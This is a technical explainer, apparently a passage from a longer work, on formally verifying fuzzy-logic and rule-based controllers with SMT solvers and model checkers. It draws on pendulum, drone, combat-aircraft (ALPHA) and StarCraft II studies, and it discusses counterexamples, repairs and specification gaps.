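*u* = 0.1 + 0.3*x₁* + 0.2*x₂* − 0.4*x₁x₂*,

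and the same query has solutions. One is *x₁* = 0.75 and *x₂* = 0.5, where *u* is 0.275. This counterexample is a missile at 7.5 km and 1,100 metres per second that causes only about a quarter of the hardest turn. No output in the cell can now exceed 0.4, its largest corner value, so every input covered by the requirement violates it and a single test would have found the fault.

Smaller faults are harder to find by testing. If the changed output is *c*, the command at *x₁* = 0.75 and *x₂* = 0.5 is 0.2 + 0.375*c*, so the requirement holds only if *c* is at least 0.8. With *c* = 0.79, the violations lie within about 95 metres and 7 metres per second of that point. A random test within the required range has about a 1 in 2,400 chance of hitting them. A grid with steps of 0.1 in each coordinate misses them, but the solver can find them with the same query.

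This requirement is simple enough to check without a solver. When one input is fixed, *u* changes linearly with the other, so its smallest value on any rectangle within a cell is at a corner, and four evaluations per cell are enough. A solver becomes more useful when the requirement also includes the aircraft's motion or several fuzzy systems that feed one another. A solver can also work without rounding. *Automated and Sound Synthesis of Lyapunov Functions with SMT Solvers* (2020) explains how Z3, a solver developed at Microsoft, stores an irrational solution exactly, as the root of a polynomial together with two fractions that enclose it.

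### The pendulum study

Arnett and colleagues applied this translation, which they presented in 2017, to a standard control problem, keeping a pendulum upright by applying a torque. Their simulated pendulum was one metre long and weighed one kilogram. The fuzzy controller's two inputs were the angle error (the target angle minus the actual one) and its rate of change. Each input had seven terms, from "negative big" to "positive big", which makes 49 rules and 36 cells. The range covered about 7 degrees either side of upright. The settings came from expert knowledge and a genetic algorithm, and in simulation the controller reached its target and settled faster than a conventional linear one.

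The first requirement was negative feedback, meaning that the torque must not push the pendulum further from upright. When the error and its rate have the same sign, the torque must have that sign too. When the signs differ, the right torque depends on the sizes of the two inputs, so the requirement does not apply. Z3 found no input that violated the requirement in any of the 36 cells.

The proof is valid, but the property is fairly easy to prove. It places no limit on the torque in the half of the input plane where the signs differ. In the other half, an engineer could reach the same result from the rule table, because every rule with two zero or positive terms has a zero or positive output, and a weighted average of such outputs cannot be negative. Arnett and colleagues describe the property as easily verified and insufficient to establish stability.

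They also tested the query by planting a fault. They changed the rule for a "negative big" error and a "negative big" rate so that its output was "positive big" instead of "negative big", which would make the controller push a falling pendulum further over. Z3 identified the cell. That rule is at a corner of the grid and affects only one cell, whereas a bad rule in the middle would affect four.

Z3's detection of the planted fault also shows that the program must have used the correct query, although an earlier draft by Arnett and colleagues misstated it. The draft gave the query as "for all inputs, the requirement fails", which is true only of a controller that is wrong everywhere, so a solver would pass nearly any faulty controller. The revised text correctly gives it as "there is an input for which the requirement fails". In the cell with the bad rule, the other three corners still have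 the correct output. If the two "big" outputs are equal and opposite, the torque has the wrong sign in only about 15% of the cell, so Z3 could catch the fault only by searching for one violating input.

### Why the stability result is inconclusive

The second requirement concerned stability, which is about motion over time. A method due to the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov reduces it to a condition on each single state. The engineer chooses a function *V* that resembles energy, being zero when the pendulum is upright and at rest, and positive otherwise. If *V* never increases in any state, a pendulum that starts close to upright stays close to it. Arnett and colleagues chose

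*V* = ½*ω*² + *a*(1 − cos *θ*),

where *θ* is the angle, *ω* is the rate at which it changes, and *a* is 243 for the fuzzy controller and 334 for the linear one. They arrived at the function by intuition and a few simulation runs.

In simulation, *V* did not increase at any of the points tested, and the pendulum returned to upright from every starting position on a grid. However, Z3 found states where *V* increases in eight of the fuzzy controller's 36 cells, and it found such states for the linear controller too.

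The linear controller is simple enough to show how the test points could miss them. Its torque is −113*θ* − 7.6*ω*, and combining this with the pendulum's equation of motion gives the rate of change of *V* as

3*ω*(116.238 sin *θ* − 113*θ* − 7.6*ω*).

At an angle of 0.1 radians and a rate of 0.02 radians per second, this is slightly positive, about 0.009. The violations fill two slivers that take up less than 1% of the region. There the pendulum is leaning and falling slowly, at less than 0.05 radians per second, while the tested range extends to 1.628. A coarser grid can miss the slivers.

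None of this means that the pendulum falls. If *V* never increases, the system is stable, but the converse does not hold, since *V* can rise briefly in a system that settles perfectly well. Another function may then succeed where the first one failed. For the linear controller such a function exists:

*V* = ½*ω*² + 169.5*θ*² − 14.715(1 − cos *θ*).

This function is zero at upright and positive elsewhere, and its rate of change is exactly −22.8*ω*², which is never positive. The linear controller is therefore stable, although Z3 correctly reported that the study's own function fails for that controller.

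Whether the fuzzy controller is stable remains an open question. The number of violating cells depends on the function. The earlier draft, which used a different function and required *V* to decrease strictly, reported two cells instead of eight. Arnett and colleagues ran 5,000 more simulations starting inside the eight cells and concluded that the controller is probably stable. This conclusion is reasonable, but it rests on simulation. A designer can still use the counterexamples to retrain the controller or adjust the function in those cells.

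A solver can also help search for the function when the engineer leaves its coefficients open and looks for values that work for every state. Arnett and colleagues tried some techniques of this kind without a conclusive result, and warn that they take a lot of computation when one function must cover many cells. *Automated and Sound Synthesis of Lyapunov Functions with SMT Solvers* automates the search with a loop. One part proposes a function, Z3 looks for a state that violates the condition, and the next proposal has to take that state into account.

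### The earlier translation into a hybrid automaton

The pendulum study, which Clark and Rattan co-wrote, took its conversion method from their paper *Piecewise Affine Hybrid Automata Representation of a Multistage Fuzzy PID Controller* (2014). A hybrid automaton is a model with a finite number of modes. Each mode has its own equations for continuous motion, and the system switches modes when a stated condition holds. For a fuzzy controller, the modes are the cells, and the system switches when an input crosses a peak. The two-page *Hybrid representation of rule-based systems* (Clark and Rattan, 2015) presented the idea for rule-based systems.

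"Affine" means that the output is a constant plus a multiple of each input, with no product term. Under the conditions above, a fuzzy system with one input is affine between two peaks, where its output is the straight line *U₀* + (*U₁* − *U₀*)*x*. A system with two inputs generally also has the product term *K₁₂x₁x₂*, which the pendulum study kept. Dropping the term lets engineers use the well-developed mathematics of linear systems, but the result then applies to an approximation of the system. Arnett and colleagues describe an earlier stability analysis by Rattan and others that assumed each mode was linear and relied on simulation data. Their own analysis used the product term and needed no such data.

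The two translations also suit different specifications. A formula for each cell is enough for an input-output property, or for a Lyapunov condition that the solver can check state by state. An automaton includes the order in which the system passes through the cells, so it suits path properties such as keeping a minimum distance. It also allows a separate Lyapunov function for each cell, which is easier to find than one function for all of them. But neighbouring functions may have different values at the border between their cells, and the engineer must then show that the system cannot gain energy by crossing it repeatedly.

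### Designs that do not fit the form

Many fuzzy controllers break one of the conditions. Some use the smaller of the two degrees as a rule's weight instead of their product. The four weights then add up to 1 at a corner of a cell but 2 in the middle, where each is 0.5. Dividing by this sum makes the output a fraction whose denominator depends on the inputs. The popular centroid method, which takes the centre of gravity of the combined output shapes, also gives fractions, and its area calculations introduce squares of the degrees. A solver can still handle these fractions exactly, because the denominator is positive and the engineer can multiply both sides of a requirement by it. But the formulas are longer and each cell splits into more cases.

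Connecting fuzzy systems in a chain raises the degree of the polynomials. If two systems with two inputs each feed a third, the third multiplies their outputs, which produces terms such as *x₁x₂x₃x₄*. Another layer can double the degree again. The number of cases also grows, because three systems with 36 cells each have up to 46,656 combinations of cells. The regions are no longer rectangles either. The third system's cell depends on the outputs of the first two, so the borders between regions are curves in the original inputs, and checking the corners is no longer enough to prove a property.

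Designers accept this drawback because a single large fuzzy system would need far more rules. Henry and colleagues estimate the remaining life of a jet engine from 13 sensor readings. One fuzzy system with three terms per reading would need 3¹³ rules, or about 1.6 million, but their tree of small systems needs 411. They describe the tree as suitable for an SMT solver because every part of it is piecewise polynomial, although they did not run one.

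A suitable solver can still fail to return an answer, as Ren, Kumar and Clark (2021) found in *ReLIC* with a fuzzy model of only four inputs. The model has 54 cases, each with a polynomial of 16 terms. One of the two properties to check was that the output stays between −1 and 1. Z3 and the other SMT solvers available in the model checker JKind never finished. Ren and colleagues then connected JKind to Redlog, a tool for quantifier elimination, which replaces a statement about some or all values of a variable with an equivalent one that does not mention the variable. For example, "there is an *x* with *y* ≥ *x*²" becomes "*y* ≥ 0". Redlog answered each query in under a second, and the whole run took less than 16 seconds on a laptop. It proved one property and gave a counterexample to the other.

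The choice of method can therefore matter more than the size of the problem. In the one polynomial that Ren and colleagues print, no input is squared, so its largest and smallest values on any box are at the corners. If all 54 cases have this form and cover boxes, evaluating the 16 corners of each box, 864 in all, would also show whether the output stays within its limit.

Z3 also cannot handle sines and cosines directly. Arnett and colleagues replaced sin *x* with the polynomial *x* − *x*³/6 + *x*⁵/120. For pendulum angles up to 7 degrees, the error is at most about one ten-billionth. But a missile can approach from any direction, and at 180 degrees the polynomial gives 0.52 instead of 0. An engineer would have to use more terms, or divide the circle into sectors with a polynomial for each, and then require the command to satisfy its limit by a margin larger than the remaining error.

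### From a pendulum to a drone

*Formal Verification of a Genetic Fuzzy System for Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Navigation* (Arnett, Ernest and colleagues, 2020) extends this work from the pendulum to a simulated drone that collects targets while flying along a corridor. Like ALPHA, the drone's controller is a genetic fuzzy tree, in which several fuzzy inference systems feed one another and an evolutionary search tunes them. Five sensors at the drone's front and sides measure the distance to the corridor walls.

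Research Outreach's *Improving the safety of unmanned aerial systems* (2022), an article produced with the researchers, lists four specifications:

- At minimum or maximum speed, the controller must not command anything beyond the drone's capabilities.
- The drone must not begin a turn if the distance ahead is less than the space it needs for turning.
- If a side sensor measures less than 50 metres to a wall, the drone must turn away from that wall.
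- In the middle of a straight corridor, a drone that is flying straight and level must continue to do so.

The trained aircraft controller also performed well in simulation, where it could fly the corridor and collect targets in many scenarios, but the formal check showed that it violated several specifications. The article does not identify them. Designers can use the counterexamples from such a check to correct the rules and then repeat the check, as *Formal verification of Fuzzy-based XAI for Strategic Combat Game* (2023) did for software that plays StarCraft 2.

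## What was checked in fuzzy-tree controllers, from ALPHA onwards

Genetic fuzzy trees, the type of controller in the corridor study, were first used in simulated air combat. Nicholas Ernest and colleagues built two, LETHA and ALPHA, for combat aircraft and said both were well suited to formal verification. Neither appears to have a published proof about evasion. The published proofs and counterexamples concern small civil drones and the units of a computer game.

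### LETHA and ALPHA

LETHA, the Learning Enhanced Tactical Handling Algorithm, was the first genetic fuzzy tree. *Genetic Fuzzy Trees and their Application Towards Autonomous Training and Control* (Ernest, Cohen and Kivelevitch, 2015) uses it to control a squadron of uncrewed aircraft flying past missile sites, enemy fighters and jamming stations. The aircraft defended themselves mainly by destroying incoming missiles in flight, using either a laser that needed time to recharge or a limited stock of small missiles. LETHA therefore mostly had to choose which weapon to use against which missile.

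In *Fuzzy Logic Based Intelligent Agents for Unmanned Combat Aerial Vehicle Control*, Ernest and Cohen (2015) describe a controller with separate branches for routing, weapons and communications. It combines fuzzy systems with conventional algorithms, for example to divide tasks between aircraft. Ernest and Cohen write that formal methods can guarantee that such a controller follows safety rules, but they state no rule and give no proof.

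ALPHA controls a group of fighters in simulated combat beyond visual range. Ernest and Cohen (2016), in *Genetic Fuzzy based Artificial Intelligence for Unmanned Combat Aerial Vehicle Control*, report that it has over 150 inputs in a mission of four aircraft against two. These include positions, speeds, accelerations and estimated missile ranges, along with past values of some of them. A single fuzzy system with 150 inputs and three terms for each would need more than 10⁷¹ rules. ALPHA instead has separate branches for high-level tactics, firing, evasion, situational awareness and "defensiveness".

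The defensiveness branch gives each aircraft a score between 0 and 100% for every threat it faces. It has two layers:

- A fuzzy system in the first layer combines the horizontal distance to the threat with the altitudes of the threat and the aircraft, and produces an "effective range".
- A second fuzzy system combines this range with the threat's direction and turning rate, both relative to the aircraft, and produces the score.

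When a missile's target is unknown to ALPHA, this score alone determines which aircraft start to evade. It also determines when they fire missiles in self-defence, and other branches use it to plan evasive manoeuvres and tactics.

The branch looks like a good candidate for an SMT solver because it depends on only five measurements. One sensible property to check is that the score never falls when a threat is closer and everything else is the same. The query would contain two copies of the branch whose inputs differ only in distance, and the solver would search for a case in which the closer threat gets the lower score. Henry and colleagues list a similar property, monotonicity, among those one could try to prove about their engine-life tree. For ALPHA, such a proof would cover when an aircraft begins to evade but not which way it turns, so the rule about a second threat would need a separate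 check.

### What the ALPHA paper reports about verification

Ernest and Cohen discuss verification in one passage near the end of the 2016 paper. They explain that a program can convert the tree at any time into a model in first-order logic (logic with variables and the phrases "for all" and "there exists"). A model checker based on an SMT solver can then check the rule structures against a set of properties "for all possible initial conditions at once". They also report that they can run ALPHA's fuzzy systems with the same algorithm that produces the logical model. This is an advantage because engineers otherwise risk verifying a model that differs from the software they run.

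The passage also mentions the translation into a hybrid automaton, which earlier work had used to show stability. For ALPHA, Ernest and Cohen consider sensitivity (how strongly each input affects the output) more interesting than stability.

All of this describes what the method can do, but the paper lists no evasion property, completed proof or counterexample. Its results are two example engagements and the judgement of Gene Lee, a retired Air Force colonel who repeatedly failed to beat ALPHA in the simulator. The abstract names verification among the strengths of this type of control, so a reader could easily assume the team had verified ALPHA.

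A completed check of the rule structures would still have left parts of the controller unchecked. Fuzzy trees can include ordinary algorithms and hand-written heuristics, and ALPHA's training also tuned thresholds and formations. ALPHA can also adjust its defensiveness factors during a mission, which changes the function a solver would have checked.

The later work of Ernest, Clark, Arnett and Cohen also appears to contain no published evasion property for ALPHA. The closest statement is in the 2022 article by Research Outreach, where the team refers to formal verification of "certain safety-critical aspects of the system" but does not name them. Henry and colleagues cited the pendulum and corridor studies as precedents for verifying fuzzy trees in November 2026. The Air Force Research Laboratory was a partner in ALPHA's development, so unpublished results may exist, but outsiders cannot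 assess them.

### The nearest published proof: drones that avoid each other

The closest match to an evasion property comes from civil aviation. *A Fuzzy Logic Approach for Separation Assurance and Collision Avoidance* (Cook, Arnett and Cohen, 2017) describes software for small drones that must avoid one another without communicating. Each drone detects others up to 185 metres away, but only in the half-circle ahead of it. Fixed rules decide whether it passes behind the other drone, passes in front of it, turns left or turns right. When it passes behind or in front, a fuzzy system sets the turn rate.

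The model checker JKind checked how two drones that can see each other choose their actions. The specifications require compatible choices. For example, if one drone passes in front, the other must pass behind, and two drones that meet head-on must both turn left or both turn right. The final rules satisfied every specification.

In an earlier version, JKind found a head-on encounter, with the drones offset by five quadrillionths of a degree, in which one drone turned left and the other right, so that they turned into each other. The cause was a range of angles that left out one of its end points. Random simulation would almost never hit this case and real traffic would rarely produce it, but the error was easy to fix once JKind had found it.

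Z3 then checked that the fuzzy systems always turn the drone in the correct direction. This proof is short enough to do by hand. Let *x* be the other drone's relative heading as a fraction of a full circle, so that 0.5 means head-on. Let *p* be the closing speed multiplied by one minus the distance, with both scaled to lie between 0 and 1. For a drone that should turn left to pass in front, the formula simplifies to

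*u* = ½[1 + *p*(1 − 4*x*)], with 0 ≤ *x* < 0.5,

where a positive *u* means a left turn. Since *p* is at most 1 and 1 − 4*x* is always greater than −1, *u* is always positive.

The same formula has a weakness that the property does not cover. In a nearly head-on encounter, 1 − 4*x* is close to −1, so the command gets weaker as the drones approach. At a relative heading of 175 degrees and close to the maximum closing speed, *u* falls from 0.5 at the edge of sensor range to 0.18 at 60 metres, the study's collision distance. All these commands have the correct sign. Cook and colleagues noticed that the turns were too weak, especially in head-on encounters, and multiplied the output by 1.58 to compensate.

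The proofs also cover only one pair of drones at a time. When a drone faces several others, the software calculates a turn rate for each and takes the average. Suppose it calculates a left turn of 0.5 for one intruder and a right turn of 0.3 for another. The average is a left turn of 0.1, which is the wrong direction for the second intruder. If the two rates are equal and opposite, the drone flies straight. The published proofs therefore do not cover the case that matters most for missile evasion, in which the aircraft turns toward one threat while avoiding another.

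Pairs of drones also collided, twice in 25,116 simulated flight hours without a separate system for keeping drones apart. The software carried out 8,252 avoidance manoeuvres in that time. The drones that collided had been flying almost side by side. They turned away from each other, lost sight of each other because their sensors face forward, and then turned back towards their routes, repeating this until they were within 60 metres. The collisions did not contradict the proofs, which were correct, because the specifications place no requirement on a drone that cannot see the other.

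### Unrepaired violations in the corridor study

The corridor drone's controller violated several of its four specifications, and Research Outreach reports that the team left the corrections to future research.

A violation may not be the controller's fault, because two of the specifications, as the article words them, can conflict. In a tight corner, the drone may have too little space ahead to be allowed to turn, yet be close enough to a side wall to be required to. In a corridor less than 100 metres wide, it can have a wall within 50 metres on each side and would then have to turn left and right at once. Training cannot remove such violations. The designers would have to change the specifications or limit the corridor shapes they apply to. Outsiders cannot tell whether such a conflict occurred without knowing which specifications the drone violated.

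### Four specifications in StarCraft II

*Formal verification of Fuzzy-based XAI for Strategic Combat Game* gives a much fuller account, including the formulas, counterexamples and repairs. Its genetic fuzzy tree plays short battles in the strategy video game StarCraft II. The tree controls six marines, an aircraft that heals them and a siege tank, against 16 fast, close-range attackers. The tank's shells also damage friendly units near the target.

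A genetic algorithm trained the tree over 50 generations of 60 candidates. Each candidate fought three battles, for a total of 9,000, and its worst result counted as its score. The best candidate won with four marines alive. When the game's built-in software controlled both sides, the marines and the tank lost, with at least seven attackers left on average.

The tree has 150 rules, divided among small fuzzy systems with two inputs each. A single system with all ten inputs, five terms per input and four outputs would need 4 × 5¹⁰, or 39,062,500, rules. These did not fit in the computer's 32 gigabytes of memory, and a reduced version with about 4.2 million rules learned much less well. Merging only the tank's three systems into one raised their rule count from 75 to 625 and gave a slightly higher final score than the tree's. The tree keeps the smaller systems because they are easier to verify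 and explain.

JKind, using Z3 as its solver, checked the trained tree against four specifications. A "bid" or "priority" is the tree's score for a possible action, and all quantities are scaled between 0 and 1.

| Specification | Condition | Required output | Result after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healing | Marine's health above 0.75 and damage rate 0 | Healing bid below 0.25 | Violated: bid of 0.3 at health 1.0 |
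| Marine fire | Target's health below 0.15 and another marine already assigned to it | Firing bid below 0.25 | Proved |
| Tank fire | Shot would damage a friendly unit, the weakest such unit has health between 0.15 and 0.40, and the shot's effectiveness is below 0.75 | Firing priority below 0.50 | Violated: priority of 0.55 at health 0.25 and effectiveness 0.5 |
| Strict tank fire | Shot would damage any friendly unit | Firing priority below 0.50 | Violated by the same case |

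The healing violation was easy to repair because a single rule determined the output at the values in the counterexample. That rule gave a "low" bid to a marine that was in very good health and not under attack, so the designers changed "low" to "very low".

The tank's priority depends on three fuzzy systems, so several repairs were possible. The designers lowered the outputs of the system that rates how safe a shot is, because this kept its terms' meanings reasonable. For the strict version, they tuned the tree further by hand until JKind proved the specification.

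These proofs show that a score stays within a limit, but that does not always limit the action. The healing aircraft treats whichever unit has the highest bid, so a healthy marine with a bid of 0.2 is still treated if every other bid is lower. The tank, by contrast, fires only when its highest priority exceeds 0.50, so a limit of 0.50 prevents the shot. A proof about ALPHA's defensiveness score would likewise have to account for how the rest of the tree uses the score.

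In the test scenario, the tank killed a friendly marine with a shot that complied with the tank-fire specification. Three attackers had surrounded the marine, and the shell killed two of them along with him. The specification protects only units with health between 0.15 and 0.40, and his health was already below that range. He died in the same way after the repair, but the repair saved a second marine, whom the original tank had killed with a later shot that violated the specification.

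JKind's result was correct for the formula, but the formula leaves out the weakest units, which a stray shell is most likely to kill. The English version also covers only friendly units "between very low and low health", so the gap did not arise in translation. The designers may have accepted it deliberately because they considered a nearly dead marine lost anyway. Either way, only a person who compares the specification with its purpose can find such a gap.

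All three authors worked for Thales, which sells the software they used. Neither that software nor the trained tree is public, so outsiders can check the reasoning but cannot rerun the proofs.

### What a repair can damage

In *Formal verification of Fuzzy-based XAI for Strategic Combat Game*, the loop of training, checking and repair had mixed effects on performance.

In the test scenario for the healing repair, the original aircraft first treated a lightly wounded marine, and a more badly wounded one died. After the repair, the aircraft treated the more badly wounded marine first, and both survived.

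With the strict repair, the tank's side lost the battle. The tank held its fire when the attackers gathered around a marine. They killed both marines and then reached the tank, which cannot hit units close to it. An evasion component could fail in the same way if a specification forbade every turn towards a second threat, including the turn that would have saved the aircraft. The study gives no new score for the main battle after any of the repairs, so their overall effect on performance is unknown.

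A repair can also break a property that held before. In the previous section's four-rule example, on how hard to turn from a missile, suppose training had left the output for a near and fast missile at 0.7 instead of 0.9. The command for a missile at 7.5 km and 1,100 metres per second would then fall to about 0.46, below the 0.5 that the specification requires.

Suppose a second specification, meant to save the aircraft's speed, limits the turn to 0.45 against missiles flying at 800 metres per second. Two repairs would satisfy the first specification:

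- If the designer raises the near-and-fast output from 0.7 to 0.8, the second specification still holds, because this rule has no weight at 800 metres per second.
- If the designer raises the near-and-slow output from 0.4 to 0.5, the command reaches 0.5 for a near missile at 800 metres per second, which breaks the second specification.

The counterexample to the first specification does not show which repair is better, since both rules have the same weight at that point.

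The StarCraft II repairs avoided this problem because healing, marine fire and tank fire use separate fuzzy systems, so changing one does not affect the others. The two tank specifications share the same systems, but any tree that satisfies the strict version also satisfies the other. A tree with both the healing repair and the strict tank repair must therefore satisfy all four specifications, although the study does not report checking one final tree against all of them.

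In ALPHA the parts are more closely connected. Ernest and Cohen note that the effective-range system is useful in many other areas, and several branches use the defensiveness score. A change that makes aircraft evade earlier could therefore also alter their angle of approach or their defensive shots. After each repair, an engineer would have to repeat the simulations and every check that depends on the changed system, because the earlier results were for a different controller.

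*Optimization with behavioral evaluation and rule base coverage*, a Thales patent, proposes checking specifications during training instead of only afterwards. A candidate loses points for each specification it violates. A critical violation might halve its score or reduce it to zero, while a minor one might lower it by 1 to 5%. A candidate that takes 70 seconds and obeys every specification can then outscore one that takes 60 seconds but violates some. This reduces the risk that a long training run produces an unusable tree.

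The StarCraft II training, however, produced 3,000 candidates. If checking each one took 16 seconds, about as long as the whole run on the four-input fuzzy model in *ReLIC*, the checks would add more than 13 hours on one computer. The penalties also do not guarantee that the final tree obeys every specification, unless the designers reject any candidate that violates one. Candidates can also avoid penalties through gaps in the specifications. For instance, a tank that never fires satisfies both tank specifications.

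The patent's other measure counts how often each fuzzy rule is active during training. A rule that is never active has no effect on the score, so its output is largely random. In an aircraft, such rules would cover the rare encounters that the training scenarios left out. A solver checks these rules along with all the others, but it can find a bad output only if that output violates a property someone has written down.

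## Reachable states: checking rule-based agents over sequences of decisions

The checks on fuzzy trees assumed that the controller always gives the same command for the same input. Many decision components have modes, timers or a record of earlier warnings, so the same missile warning can lead to different commands. To prove a rule about such a component, a model checker has to search over sequences of inputs to find which combinations of mode and memory can arise.

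### A fault on the third step

Suppose a component has three modes: cruise, evade and recover. At each step it receives a missile warning on the left, a warning on the right, or no warning. It also stores which side the last missile came from.

| Mode | Warning | Command | Next mode | Memory afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise | None | Fly straight | Cruise | Empty |
| Cruise or evade | Left or right | Turn away from the missile | Evade | Side of this warning |
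| Evade | None | Fly straight | Recover | Unchanged |
| Recover | None | Turn back to course, towards the remembered side | Cruise | Empty |
| Recover | Opposite to the remembered side | Turn away from the missile | Evade | Side of this warning |
| Recover | Same as the remembered side | Turn back to course, towards the remembered side | Cruise | Empty |

The last row reflects the designer's assumption that a warning from that side during recovery must come from the missile the aircraft has just dodged, and that the aircraft can therefore ignore it.

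The specification is "always, if there is a warning on one side, the command is not a turn towards that side". The component starts in cruise with an empty memory. It meets the specification for all three possible first inputs and all nine sequences of two inputs, but violates it for two of the 27 sequences of three inputs. In one, a missile appears on the left and the aircraft turns right. The warning stops and the aircraft flies straight. A second missile then appears on the left, and the aircraft turns left towards it.

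A query about a single input can miss this component's fault or report violations that no flight could produce. It misses the fault if the engineer fixes the mode and memory at their starting values, because the solver then never reaches the faulty row. Leaving them free allows the solver to find the fault, but the search also covers combinations that never occur, such as recovery with an empty memory.

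### Four ways to search

Explicit-state search, described earlier for the patrol example, lists states one by one. Here, three modes and three memory values give nine possible states. From the start, the checker reaches evade and then recover, each with either side remembered, and then the violation. If the designer changes the last row so that every warning during recovery triggers a turn away, the checker finds five reachable states, tries three inputs in each and finds no violation.

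Timers make such lists long. Suppose the aircraft must fly straight for ten seconds before it turns back, and the component counts the time in hundredths of a second. Recovery alone has 2,000 states. Symbolic search replaces them with one formula: "the mode is recover, the memory holds a side, and the timer is between 1 and 1,000". In each round, the checker computes a formula for all states one step further on, and it stops when a round adds nothing new. The formula saves computer memory, but the checker may still need a thousand rounds to follow the timer to the end.

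Bounded checking asks a solver for a violation within a fixed number of steps. For three steps of the original component, the query is

start(*x₀*) ∧ step(*x₀*, *w₁*, *x₁*) ∧ step(*x₁*, *w₂*, *x₂*) ∧ bad(*x₂*, *w₃*),

where each *x* is a mode and memory, each *w* is a warning, and "bad" means that the component responds to the last warning by turning towards it. The solver finds the two faulty sequences. The same query for one or two steps has no solution. With the ten-second timer, the shortest faulty sequence has just over 1,000 steps, so an engineer who checked only the first 100 would find nothing.

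K-induction adds a second query to cover sequences of any length. Suppose the engineer wants to prove that the memory is never empty during recovery, because an empty memory would leave the return turn without a direction. Ordinary induction requires that the starting state satisfies the property and that any state satisfying it leads only to states that also satisfy it. The second condition fails here because a state in evade mode with an empty memory satisfies the property, since the mode is not recover, but if there is no warning, the next state is in recover mode with an empty memory.

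That starting point never occurs in flight because the component stores a side whenever it enters or stays in evade. With *k* = 2, the solver searches for two consecutive states that satisfy the property, followed by a third that violates it. It finds none because no state leads to evade with an empty memory. Together with a check of the first two states of every run, this result proves the property for runs of any length.

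A larger *k* does not always help. If the component stored the side only on entering evade and kept its old memory while the warning lasted, the state of being in evade with an empty memory could follow itself, and the solver could build a false chain of any length. The engineer can rule out such chains by requiring all the states in a chain to be different, or by first proving that the memory is never empty in evade. JKind, which checked the StarCraft II tree, uses k-induction.

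### An agent that obeys the Rules of the Air

The most detailed studies of rule-based decisions in aircraft concern civil uncrewed flight. A group centred on the University of Liverpool asked whether software that replaces a pilot makes the decisions that Britain's Rules of the Air require of pilots. In *Formal Methods for the Certification of Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, Webster, Fisher and colleagues drew on consultations with researchers at BAE Systems and began with a small model for SPIN, an explicit-state model checker.

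The model has four communicating parts. The Executive makes the decisions, while the other parts represent a sensor unit, a navigation manager and air traffic control. When the sensor unit reports an aircraft approaching head-on, the Executive enters an emergency mode and turns right. Once the danger has passed, it resumes what it was doing before, so it has to store its earlier mode and heading.

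Webster and colleagues chose three rules and wrote them in temporal logic, where □ means "always":

- □(object approaching → direction is right)
- □((changing heading ∧ no object approaching ∧ near an aerodrome ∧ not told otherwise) → direction is not right)
- □(taxiing to the runway → has clearance to taxi)

SPIN found that the model satisfied all three formulas. The researchers chose the first two partly because the rules can conflict, since an aircraft near an aerodrome must normally turn left, but one that meets another head-on must turn right. The second formula removes the conflict by adding the words "no object approaching", which are not in the rule as quoted in the paper. As in the earlier examples of the ridge and the missiles, people decided which duty had priority before the model checker ran.

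The first formula also shows that this model is far from representing missile evasion. "Object approaching" is either true or false, so the model cannot describe one aircraft ahead and another to the right. To support a specification about a second threat, the model would need a separate position for each threat, and each added threat would increase the number of states.

The group then wrote a fuller version in Gwendolen, a programming language for rational agents. A Gwendolen program stores "goals" and "beliefs", which are facts it has received or worked out. The agent had 44 plans, each with a trigger, a condition on the beliefs and goals, and a list of actions. SPIN cannot read Gwendolen, so the group used AJPF, a model checker for agent programs that allows specifications to refer directly to beliefs and goals.

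In the later *Generating Certification Evidence for Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Using Model Checking and Simulation*, Webster, Cameron and colleagues extended the agent to complete missions with eleven flight phases, including emergency avoidance. They wrote 23 properties, 15 from interviews with experts about airmanship (the good judgement expected of a pilot) and the rest from the Rules of the Air. The agent queries its sensors and other subsystems one at a time, partly to reduce the number of states AJPF has to search.

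Using AJPF, Webster and colleagues found that one version of the agent violated a requirement. They traced the error, corrected the program and checked it again. The same program also flew a simulated aircraft, so the correction applied to the software itself and not only to a separate model of it.

A property about beliefs covers only the agent's reasoning. If the specification is "when the agent believes that an aircraft is approaching, it turns right", an agent with a broken sensor satisfies it even if it flies straight into an aircraft it never detected.

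### Implicit and explicit environment models

Webster and colleagues distinguish two kinds of environment model. An implicit model describes the world only through the readings the agent may receive. In the SPIN study, alerts could come at any time and in any order, and the model contained no positions or speeds. An explicit model represents physical quantities such as distance and time.

The implicit model is simpler, and for some purposes it gives a stronger proof. If the agent obeys a rule for every sequence of alerts, it also obeys the rule for the sequences that real aircraft can cause, whatever their speeds. But the model also includes physically impossible sequences, so checking it can reveal violations that could not happen in flight. For example, a requirement that the aircraft eventually lands would fail if the model allowed alerts to continue forever.

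An implicit model also cannot express a minimum distance. One of the Rules of the Air requires 500 feet of separation during low flying, and Webster and colleagues applied it to the entire flight as a reasonable reading of the general duty to avoid a danger of collision. They built a more explicit model and used it to prove that the agent always stays at least 500 feet from an intruding aircraft.

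That proof depends on how the model represents the intruder's motion, including the time step it uses. Two aircraft approaching head-on at a combined 200 metres per second are within 500 feet of each other for about 1.5 seconds, so a model that updates their positions every second will register the violation. A missile closing at 1,200 metres per second is within 500 feet for only a quarter of a second, and the same model would miss about three in four such passes.

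The group proposed checking the explicit model against flight simulation. They connected the agent to a detailed simulation of an aircraft in civil airspace, where engineers can compare the simulated flights with the motion the model assumes. If the two differ, the engineers correct the model or the agent and run the model checker again. The comparison can expose a wrong assumption about turn rates or delays, but the simulator may contain the same mistakes as the model.

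### Three faults in NASA's ICAROUS

ICAROUS is a NASA software prototype for uncrewed aircraft that combines separate modules for tasks such as avoiding traffic and staying out of forbidden areas. Some of its core algorithms, including the one for detecting and avoiding other aircraft, already had formal proofs. In *Preliminary Application of Formal Verification to an Autonomy Architecture for Unmanned Aircraft* (2024), Humphrey and Muñoz used SPIN to check how the software switches between modules.

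ICAROUS gives each phase of flight a handler, a piece of code that starts when its trigger becomes true. Only one handler runs at a time, and one with higher priority interrupts the others. The developers knew that the handler for following the flight plan did not start after take-off as it should, and had added code to start it manually. Humphrey and Muñoz wrote a SPIN model of the relevant code by hand, with a six-point flight plan, and found three faults, each of which came to light after they had repaired the one before:

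- The handler waited for a variable to take the value "flight", but no part of the program ever set that value. After take-off, the model looped forever with every trigger false.
- Once the handler could start, it restarted repeatedly and sent the flight plan again each time.
- When the landing handler interrupted it, the program marked the flight-plan handler as finished without running its closing steps.

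An evasion component could easily contain the third kind of fault. A missile warning would interrupt the cruise handler, and the program might skip the steps that save the old course or switch off a timer. The error would appear only when the aircraft tried to resume its flight.

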